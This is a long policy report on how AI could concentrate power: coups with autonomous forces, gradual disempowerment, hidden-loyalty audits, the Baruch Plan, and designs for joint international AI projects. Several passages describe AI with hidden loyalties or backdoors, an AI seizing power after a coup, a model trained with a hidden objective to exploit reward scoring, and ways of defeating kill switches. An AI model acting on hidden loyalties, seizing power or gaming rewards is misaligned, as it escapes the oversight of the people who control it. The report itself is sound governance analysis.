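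Human soldiers are the largest obstacle to seizing power today. Armies buy new equipment slowly and have good reasons to distrust a weapon that nobody can overrule. But an autonomous force that made up only 5% of an army's strength and obeyed one person might be able to take the capital if the human units couldn't tell who was winning. The plotters would be much less likely to succeed if the human units kept their own communications and had decided in advance how to respond. Forethought expects military competition to speed up automation, and an army that feared losing a war might accept risks it would normally reject.

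The AI systems might refuse to help, since developers train them to reject many harmful requests. This would be a real barrier for outsiders, but a company's leaders could remove it. Staff at AI companies often have access to versions with few or no safeguards. A model can therefore be relied on to refuse its owner's harmful requests only if people other than the owner control its training and can check the result.

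Plotters would also have to trust the AI. If hidden loyalties are hard for auditors to find, a general who hands an army to AI can't rule them out either, and the AI might also have goals that nobody intended. Forethought warns that the AI could take power for itself after an initially successful coup. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a considerable risk of prison or death.

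### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes better and cheaper than humans at more jobs, each employer or agency has a reason to use less human labour, and any that hold back lose out to their competitors.

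Voters could use the state to protect people's incomes, but companies that profit from automation would have more money to spend on lobbying and persuasion. If that worked, they would gain still more money and influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this cycle could continue until people had permanently lost the ability to change course. Unlike a coup, it might leave no human in charge, because even the companies' owners would have to follow their AI's advice or fall behind competitors who did.

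Norway is a partial counterexample. Its government earns a great deal from oil and remains democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. But Norwegians still do nearly all the country's work and pay most of its taxes. No country has yet tested whether good institutions survive when the state needs neither its people's work nor their taxes.

There are also outcomes between these two. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Qureshi, Hadshar discussed gradual changes that could leave a small elite in control. In one of her scenarios, American elections continue and most voters grow richer. They choose whichever candidate offers the most attractive benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone hears. Nobody needs to break the law for this to happen. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly judges that a consolidation of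 power is probably more plausible than a coup.

Gradual change seems likely to meet less resistance than a sudden seizure of power, because soldiers never face a single moment when they have to choose a side. But it should also be slower and more visible, so voters would have more chances to reverse it. Data centre owners gain power either way. If the change is gradual, their power comes from the income that AI earns, so taxes and wider ownership would matter more than searching for hidden loyalties.

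### What the safeguards would cost

Forethought wants developers to train AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security. Developers already write documents that describe how models should behave, train the models to follow them, and monitor use. But in April 2025, Forethought wrote that these rules were not designed to prevent coups, because AI was too weak to help much with one.

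A ban on helping with coups is easier to write than to enforce. Someone who finds a flaw in military software may want to fix it or exploit it, and it may take a long record of their activity to tell which. If people and AI agents at a company made 10 million requests a day and a monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 1,000 false alarms to check daily. Armies would face a different problem, because a weapon that can refuse illegal orders may sometimes refuse a legal one in battle.

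Forethought also wants government AI not to serve partisan interests, which matters because a leader may be able to change the law. The principle is good but very hard to turn into instructions, since almost everything an elected government does may help its party.

An audit for hidden loyalties requires access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code and records of its development. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model from outside and couldn't see its training data, did not. The objective was to exploit flaws in how the training scored answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about loyalty to a person.

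Companies would have to show auditors some of their most valuable secrets. They have accepted limited outside review, as when METR examined Anthropic, but the audits promised in the September 2026 accord focus more on intrusions and internal controls than on a model's loyalties. An easier measure is to record a fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty already present when it was recorded.

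A government that buys AI from several developers loses less if one of them is compromised. However, it has to pay for extra security reviews and integration, and sometimes has to use a model that isn't the best. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, so this safeguard partly exists, but these agreements don't guarantee that critical systems use more than one supplier.

Armies have long divided their forces so that no commander controls enough of them for a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that dividing control of computing in the same way works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose a country could stop a misused government AI by a court order, by a vote in the legislature, or by switching to a second supplier's model. A cloud company would carry out the court order or the vote, so plotters would have to control both that company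 and the second supplier. If the second supplier rented its chips from the same cloud company, controlling the cloud company would be enough. A government that judges its safety by the number of its AI suppliers will therefore overestimate it when those suppliers share data centres.

**Access for more than one branch of government.** Hadshar also wants legislatures and courts to have the best AI, so that they can understand and challenge what the executive is doing. They would need secure computers and trained staff, and each new group of users would make it a little easier for spies or criminals to obtain dangerous capabilities. Forethought would share strategic advice widely but at first limit hacking tools to people who secure critical systems. The main arrangements Washington made in 2026 serve the executive. Congress can buy the same commercial models as everyone else, which helps as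 long as the executive has nothing much better.

A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many potential plotters would act only if seizing power were easy, and that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent, such as contract terms that a government can't rewrite alone. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that example look rather optimistic, because Hegseth could blacklist the company for refusing to change its contract even though he couldn't rewrite it himself. A president could even use the fear of a corporate coup to justify putting allies in charge of an AI company.

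Forethought also suggests giving other countries a say, as the Quebec Agreement did during the Manhattan Project. In 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945 and gave up its veto in January 1948. Britain had no bomb factories of its own in 1943 and could have done little if the United States had ignored the agreement.

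## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, eighteen months before Britain gave up its veto, the United States offered to give up much more. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to put them, its bomb factories and the world's uranium under an international authority. This is the clearest case of a state offering to give up its monopoly on a potentially dominant technology. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb three years later.

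American officials made the offer partly because they doubted the monopoly would last. In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no single nation could keep them to itself. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

### An authority that would own the mines

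The State Department asked five consultants to work out what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Their work is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Dean Acheson of the State Department headed the committee that received it.

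Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first tried to design an inspection system but concluded that inspection alone would fail. Atomic power and atomic bombs need the same uranium and much of the same equipment, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors to check the staff as well as the instruments. Good scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would soon be unable to recognise a new kind of bomb factory.

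The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. With a licence, countries could run small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and eventually generate power. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a violation, so inspectors would have to find it but wouldn't have to prove what the ore was for.

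The Authority could not defend its plants against the countries they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs and not fall behind.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and its plants in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and noted that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the American plants would still be on American soil.

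### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but let private companies do more of the mining and refining, and he added punishments for violations. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 14 | Gromyko Plan, June 19 |
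|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at a late stage, with no date | The US gives them up once controls work | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | The report leaves punishment open | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | National laws punish offenders, and the Security Council keeps its veto |

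Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto UN action against a violator. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time for debate.

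Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. In their view, the only serious penalty for a great power was war, and if the system broke down that badly, a Security Council veto would not stop the other powers from fighting. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, agree, and add that Baruch emphasized the issue so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

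The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium resources, which would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs and built more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's sequence was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

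The Soviet position on inspection shifted slightly. In July, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive showing that in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned in October that the country appeared to oppose verification altogether, so Stalin may have approved the change mainly for the sake of appearances.

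At the end of December 1946, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, although talks continued until November 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it.

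Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the programme. If Gromyko was right, no American concession would have won Stalin's agreement. But this is one man's recollection, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Stalin also had other reasons to distrust the plan. Inspectors could have found targets for American bombers, and the United States and its allies dominated the UN.

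The American terms made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse. They don't fully explain the refusal, though, because the gentler Acheson-Lilienthal version also let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. It is also unclear what order of steps would have been fair. The two sides could have moved in small steps at the same time, but they had very different things to give up. The United States could rebuild a bomb if the Soviet Union cheated, but the Soviet Union couldn't take back the location of a mine once it had revealed it. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have frightened the Soviet Union, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that avoided this.

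American politics also narrowed the offer. Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the consultants' report partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. The army was demobilising, so many officials wanted to keep the bomb as a cheap defence of Western Europe. Some supported international control only as long as the United States did not have to give up anything important.

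Espionage explains why the American nuclear monopoly was short better than it explains why the talks failed. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 made sharing secrets harder to defend in Washington, but historians disagree about how much it changed American policy. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote questions for the spies and judged their answers, according to the Wilson Center. Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb while American officials were still worrying about disclosures that might save a rival a year. The Soviet Union also learned from the Smyth Report, an official account of the American bomb project that was sold to the public, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian.

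### What the monopoly was worth

The monopoly lasted from the first American test in July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949. One American war plan had assumed it would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium, and the United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. This early attempt at denial failed because American officials badly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could find a substitute, a problem that also applies to chips.

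At the time of the vote, the American arsenal probably held fewer than a dozen bombs, which crews had to assemble before use. Zaidi and Dafoe count 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.

Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe list many reasons why Truman didn't attack. The public was tired of war. The air force had few bombs and too little intelligence on Soviet atomic sites to know where to drop them. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Many officials also thought the Soviets were years from a bomb, and this overconfidence may have helped prevent a war.

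The bomb was not much use in diplomacy either. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first expected it to strengthen his hand with the Soviets, and accepted a more cooperative policy after finding that it didn't. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, concludes that the bomb's great power made it "an unusable weapon" for influencing which side countries joined. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia became Communist states during the American monopoly, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. The bomb may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, but American military leaders generally thought the Soviets wanted to avoid war anyway.

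The United States had a weapon that nobody else had and still lacked a decisive strategic advantage. That should make people cautious about assuming that the first country to reach superintelligence would automatically dominate the rest. However, the bomb could do little except destroy cities, while an AI monopoly could also help its holder spy, disable enemy weapons, or get rich without killing anybody. The holder would have many more ways to use its advantage, and a smaller share of them would provoke a war.

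### Uranium and chips

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study for people interested in governing AI, but warn that it covers a single case and that AI differs from atomic energy in many ways. For compute, the most important difference is in the material that an authority would control.

Barnard and colleagues thought their problem was manageable because bombs required uranium. They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if someone could have extracted atomic energy from clay or iron. AI has a similar limit, since frontier models require advanced chips. In some respects, chips are easier to control than uranium, which occurs in many countries, because all advanced chipmakers depend on ASML and large data centres are visible in satellite images.

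Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so a ban on private mining would have done little economic harm. Chips that can train a dangerous model also run models that answer customers' questions and write software, and private companies own most of these chips. Owning them therefore can't be a warning sign, as an unauthorised mine would have been. An authority could limit how many chips anyone may own in one place, but somebody would still have to check what the owners below the limit were doing.

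The limit would also become outdated. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, even if chips did not improve. Bomb designers also learned to use less material, but far more slowly.

The consultants of 1946 hoped to give countries "denatured" uranium and plutonium, treated so that nobody could use them in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible. Nvidia's H20 chip was a rough equivalent because it was poor for training, but a buyer who already has the weights of a capable model could still run a very large AI workforce on such chips.

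AI models are also easier to copy than atomic bombs. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and separation plants, while a thief with stolen weights needs only chips to run the model.

### No single owner and no test explosion

In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could offer to hand them over. Today it would first have to buy or seize frontier models and data centres from several companies, whose shareholders would object. Its order against Anthropic showed that it can stop a company in an evening, but taking over the company's work would be much harder.

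The United States also has no monopoly on AI to give up, which might make an agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the 1946 talks would have had a better chance if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, because each could then have given up the same things. American and Chinese models are only months apart, so the two governments could more easily make matching promises about models than about compute, where the American lead is around sevenfold or more.

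*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how AI researchers use this history, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) concluded that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that a proposal that locks in one nation's technological advantage won't look fair to its rivals. An agreement to freeze each country's compute at its present level would preserve the American lead, so China would see it as unfair even if Americans offered it sincerely.

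Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, while many of AI's worst dangers are still predictions. Outsiders can also detect a nuclear explosion, whereas a company can finish a powerful model and use it for months without any visible event. But detecting explosions gave only late warning, because American intelligence had little idea how far the Soviet programme had got until a test showed that it had succeeded. An AI agreement would need evidence from much earlier, such as records of large training runs, and governments would have to decide what to look for without an event like Hiroshima to persuade them of the danger.

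Another problem is knowing when to stop building. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau in the value of AI. If there isn't one, a government that agrees to a limit gives up more each year and is more tempted to cheat.

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the plan's failure as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit everyone. It still argues for international rules, and cites the later US-Soviet arms limitation agreements as proof that bitter rivals can make them. Others have revived the consultants' original idea, proposing that states jointly own dangerous AI development.

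Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The history supports this if "feasible" means acceptable to governments. After Baruch's plan failed, they created the IAEA in 1957, a much weaker body that doesn't own the world's uranium. But they accepted it only after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, and it did not restrain the countries that were already ahead. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them. Partial measures can keep more countries from getting a dangerous technology without reducing the power of the first few to get it.

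## A joint international AI project

In a joint international AI project, several states would own and govern one developer, which would train the most capable models and share them, or the profits from them, among its members. This applies to AI the 1946 consultants' idea that an international authority should do the dangerous nuclear work itself. Supporters hope the project would end the race between developers without letting any one company or government win it.

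Proposals for a joint project differ on who belongs, how members vote, where the chips and model weights are kept, and whether anyone else may still build frontier models. The project is one more competitor if others may build them, but a ban gives it a monopoly, and its voting rules then determine who controls the technology.

### Four designs

Demis Hassabis's idea of a "CERN for AI", from about a decade ago, is the best-known proposal for a joint project and the least detailed. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes it as pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project, which could occupy several sites. According to Axios (2025), Hassabis said in February 2025 that rules for AI had to be international but had no specific recipe for getting there. His detailed plan of July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*,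 instead proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models and leave separate companies to build them.

CERN gives each member state one vote in its council and sets contributions by national income. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A frontier AI project could hardly follow that last rule, because publishing the weights would give everyone its best model.

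In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits equitably. The proposal did not address the hardest part, which is how to get governments to agree to such a ban.

**Intelsat for AGI.** Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat was a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turned the idea into a draft treaty, which is a work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New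 Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States lead a public-private partnership with its democratic allies, including Taiwan, and with companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. He rejected CERN as a model because particle physics has little military value, so rivals can safely share it. He preferred the F-35 fighter programme, which ran late and over budget but let allies pay different amounts for different levels of access.

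| | CERN for AI | Global project | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries that pool resources | Any state that accepts the ban | Nine founders, then others that invest | The US, its allies and companies |
| Voting | One vote per state, if it copied CERN | A UN-led version could face Security Council vetoes | By investment, with 52% for the US | Probably none; the US consults and decides |
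| Compute | Shared, on one site or several | Only the project may train advanced AI | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | In the US, under American security |
| Weights | Unsettled | The project keeps them | Encrypted and split among the founders | Held centrally, or copied to licensed bodies |
| Benefits | New models for participating countries | Shared among members | Profits by investment, plus 10% of equity for countries that follow the rules | Access for members, with the US first |

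### How the allied partnership would become a monopoly

Belfield's partnership would grow in five phases. In the first, the members would agree on money, private partners and a site. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would commit to buying the next one. In the second phase, it would build a cluster and train a frontier model, with risk assessments throughout and enough security to withstand state spies. Users in member countries could use the model through a central service. Alternatively, licensed companies or agencies could hold the weights, and they would be monitored to stop them from copying the model or training it to do something dangerous.

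If the pilot worked, the third phase would repeat it every year or two with newer chips and more money, similar to how CERN paid for successively larger accelerators. Members would not have to commit to the full cost at the start and could leave if the project went badly.

The fourth phase would bring in the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would not ban private frontier training, but manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership, for a set period. After training its models, the partnership could pass the chips on to licensed users. Companies could join, train smaller models, or build products on the partnership's models.

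Belfield acknowledges that a joint project would concentrate frontier training further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He answers that rising costs had already left only four or five giant companies and their partners at the frontier, and that companies outside the partnership might otherwise cut corners to keep up. But four companies can still check one another's models and compete for customers, so going from four to one is a much larger change than going from five to four.

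The fifth phase would be agreements with adversaries. Belfield would not invite China to join the partnership, because of the risk of theft, but thinks the partnership could show China evidence about training runs.

Priority access to chips may not be enough to create a monopoly. China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute, yet its best models are only three to nine months behind. An American company with older chips, experienced researchers and access to the partnership's models might stay just as close. To get much further ahead, the partnership would have to restrict older chips too, or stop selling access to its best models. Either step would make it less popular with the companies it needs.

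### Who can outvote whom

Suppose a lead state holds 50.1% of a project and five partners hold 15%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 4.9%.

| Rule | What the lead state needs to pass a decision | What the partners can do |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of shares | Nobody else | Nothing, even if all five agree |
| Two-thirds of shares | Another 16.6 points, so at least two partners | The two largest can block it with help from the third or fourth |
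| Majority of states | Three partners | Any four can outvote it |
| Consensus | All five partners | Any one can block it |

The two-thirds rule gives the partners influence only if they vote together. The lead state could win over two of them by offering better access to chips, then ignore the rest. It is also the only member that can block a proposal alone.

Belfield discusses making decisions by one vote per state, by consensus, or by votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the United States to insist on making the decisions itself. Allies could still complain or withdraw. A threat to withdraw would be serious from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but weak from a country that contributed only money.

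Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the vote, the eight other founders a combined 15%, and countries that follow the rules 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

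The requirement for six founders is probably the more important one. Companies could buy shares from the 23% but would get no votes. If they bought all of it and the treaty counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%, giving the United States two-thirds of the vote by itself. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52%, however many shares companies bought.

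Forethought hopes that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to slide into dictatorship, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and each country would fear losing out to the others. If each of the nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project, the chance that at least six did would be under 0.01%. On ordinary decisions, though, only the American president's intentions would matter, so the chance that the decision-maker wanted to abuse the project would still be 10%. The leaders are not really independent either, since most of the other eight countries rely on American military protection.

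The list of major decisions is therefore crucial. Forethought's list includes the choice of AI company, limits on the values and loyalties the AI may have, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. It omits how the project divides its chips and who may use a model before deployment. Partners would be wise to ask for both to be added, because an AI workforce inside the project could be very powerful before anyone deployed it.

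### Switches and split keys

Votes would mean little if the United States could seize the data centres and carry on alone. Forethought proposes two safeguards. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

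Cryptographers have known how to split a secret in this way since the 1970s. A key can be divided into nine pieces so that any six reconstruct it and five reveal nothing. But chips need usable weights to run a model, so once the founders had unlocked the weights for a data centre in Texas, whoever controlled the building might be able to copy them. Keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips would help, but the founders would have to trust the chips' designer, probably an American company.

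Kill switches have the opposite problem. If any one founder could use them, the project would have nine possible points of failure. If each government had a 1% chance per year of pressing its switch by mistake, in a dispute or after a hack, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be almost 9%. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce that risk but slow their response to a seizure. The switches also have to withstand an owner with soldiers and engineers on the site, and nobody has shown that they can.

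The half of the compute outside the United States may be a better safeguard. Six founders other than the United States would be technically able to unlock the weights and run the model on their own territory, even without enough votes to do so lawfully. That ability would make an American seizure less rewarding, but it would also make it harder to win support for the plan in Washington.

### Why the United States would join

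The United States already leads in AI, so a joint project has to offer it something better than continuing alone. The simplest incentive is sharing the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the countries that receive the reserved 10% of equity paid nothing for it, the other investors would share the whole cost, and the United States would pay 52/90 of it, about $578 billion. It would save about $422 billion compared with paying for the training run alone, and would own 52% of the project.

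This incentive looks weaker now than when Belfield wrote. He expected a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies, but Anthropic alone now owes $276 billion to three cloud providers. If private investors will fund such clusters, the US government has less need for allied money.

Allies control parts of the chip supply chain that are harder to replace, particularly ASML's lithography machines and the factories in Taiwan and South Korea. A joint project could guarantee the United States priority access to chips and persuade suppliers to expand. Forethought adds that some of the best researchers, American and foreign, might refuse to work on a purely national project but accept strict security for a shared one.

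Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, or build a project of their own. Belfield thinks a rival allied project could combine Dutch machines, East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection against China, so the threat would mainly help allies get better terms.

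What the United States would give up depends on the design. In Belfield's version, it would share access and some information but keep control of decisions, the site and security. In Forethought's, it would also give up the right to train the largest models outside the project, put half the compute abroad, and need the support of five other founders before it could deploy a model. Washington would find Belfield's version much easier to accept because it constrains the United States so little.

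Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity than to expect an intelligence explosion. If they see it as comparable to electricity, they would care mostly about sharing costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they would pay almost anything to lead, but other countries would be frightened enough to make more serious threats, and an agreement would become more likely. The joint project may therefore need a shock that leaves very little time to negotiate it.

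Intelsat offers some encouragement that a country will give up majority control of a joint project. The American participant, Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member at 40%. Forethought's treaty copies this approach by making the first arrangement temporary, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. However, Intelsat was a telephone and television network. After the Manhattan Project, the United States cut Britain and Canada off from most nuclear cooperation, even though both had contributed scientists and research. A superintelligent AI would give its owner power much closer to that of the bomb than to that of a communications network.

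### Who would share the benefits

Under Forethought's plan, a country that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" even if it never joined the project. It would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, permission to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the reserved equity. Half of that equity would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. Countries that refused to stop training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

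If the project earned $100 billion a year, the half shared by population would be worth $5 billion, or about 68 cents for each of the roughly 7.4 billion people outside the founding countries. At $10 trillion a year, each person would get about $68, which would matter in the poorest countries but would not make anyone rich. Access to the models could easily be worth more than the dividend, and it would be easier to withdraw. Since the founders decide who is in good standing, a poor country that depended on the AI would have good reason not to vote against them elsewhere.

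Belfield's partnership would give outsiders less. He notes that poorer countries have sometimes traded things that rich countries wanted, such as genetic resources, for a share of the benefits, and suggests that training data might be used in a similar way. He does not specify the terms of such a deal.

### Whether one project would be safer

Belfield ranked a private project, a national one and an allied one on seven qualities. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgements rather than measurements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Most of them depend on the allies having real influence, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that Washington would make the decisions.

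The main argument for a joint project, like Aschenbrenner's for a national one, is that it could gain a lead long enough to pause for safety. To get that lead, Forethought proposes that the project train models three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, and accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner. This is worthwhile only if the members then agree to slow down. A president who expected to win a war with the next model might not agree, and could decide most questions without the other members' consent.

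A monopoly would also mean that a hidden flaw in the only frontier model would affect every government and business that used it. Belfield worries that one approach to training might crowd out better ones.

Slower work is a less clear-cut drawback. Committees would delay releases, which is partly intended. Strict security would also slow research, since staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, and the project might exclude many foreign researchers. These delays need not be dangerous while the project's lead is secure. If outsiders were only a few months behind, however, a delay could lose the project its lead and give members a reason to skip the tests it was set up to make possible.

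China would be the largest country outside the project. Belfield thinks China would fear a surprise attack less from a joint project, because a president would have to persuade allies or hide a great deal from them. That may not be enough to prevent sabotage, if China attacks whenever q × p × L > C. With q at 0.5 and C at 10, reducing China's expected loss (L) from 100 to 70 raises the chance of dominance (p) above which it would attack from 0.2 to about 0.29. But if pooling allied chips and talent raised that chance from 0.15 to 0.35, China would have a reason to attack the joint project that it didn't have with the national one.

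Forethought's invitation to China is unlikely to solve this. China would have to stop training its own frontier models and buy a minority share in a project that the United States could always block and usually control. Beijing objected to export controls on chips, which restrict it much less. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by founding a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A similar split over AI might be less safe, because the two blocs would be racing to superintelligence.

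A global project would include China, and Forethought considers it more legitimate, but it would also give authoritarian governments more influence. A government that could accept neither more authoritarian influence nor American control might prefer several regulated companies to any merger. Forethought tentatively favours its own plan but concedes that well-regulated private development might concentrate power less.

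### What governments had backed by December 2026

Seven European countries backed a modest version of the CERN idea on December 2, 2026, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private effort to advance European research in sovereign AI. The planned laboratory will be non-profit, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

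Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and should have 100 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year. If each matched an H100, they would have about 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2. EFAI might find a better method that larger developers have missed, but it could not outspend them. The announced plan also gives it no exclusive right to build anything.

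Researchers, rather than governments, proposed the Intelsat plan and the allied partnership. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said the Trump administration had responded positively in private, but to his proposed testing body rather than to a joint project. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could supervise several developers without merging them, and governments would not have to agree on who owned the result.

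## An international inspectorate for AI compute

An international inspectorate would check whether AI developers follow agreed rules, without building any AI itself. Companies and states would keep their chips, models and profits, so they could accept it more easily than a joint project to build AI. But they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, and whoever directed the inspectors could gain a good deal of power over those companies and states.

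### What the IAEA can and cannot do

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 not to acquire them, and lets the IAEA check. Governments declare their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the records. They aim to notice if enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium, goes missing.

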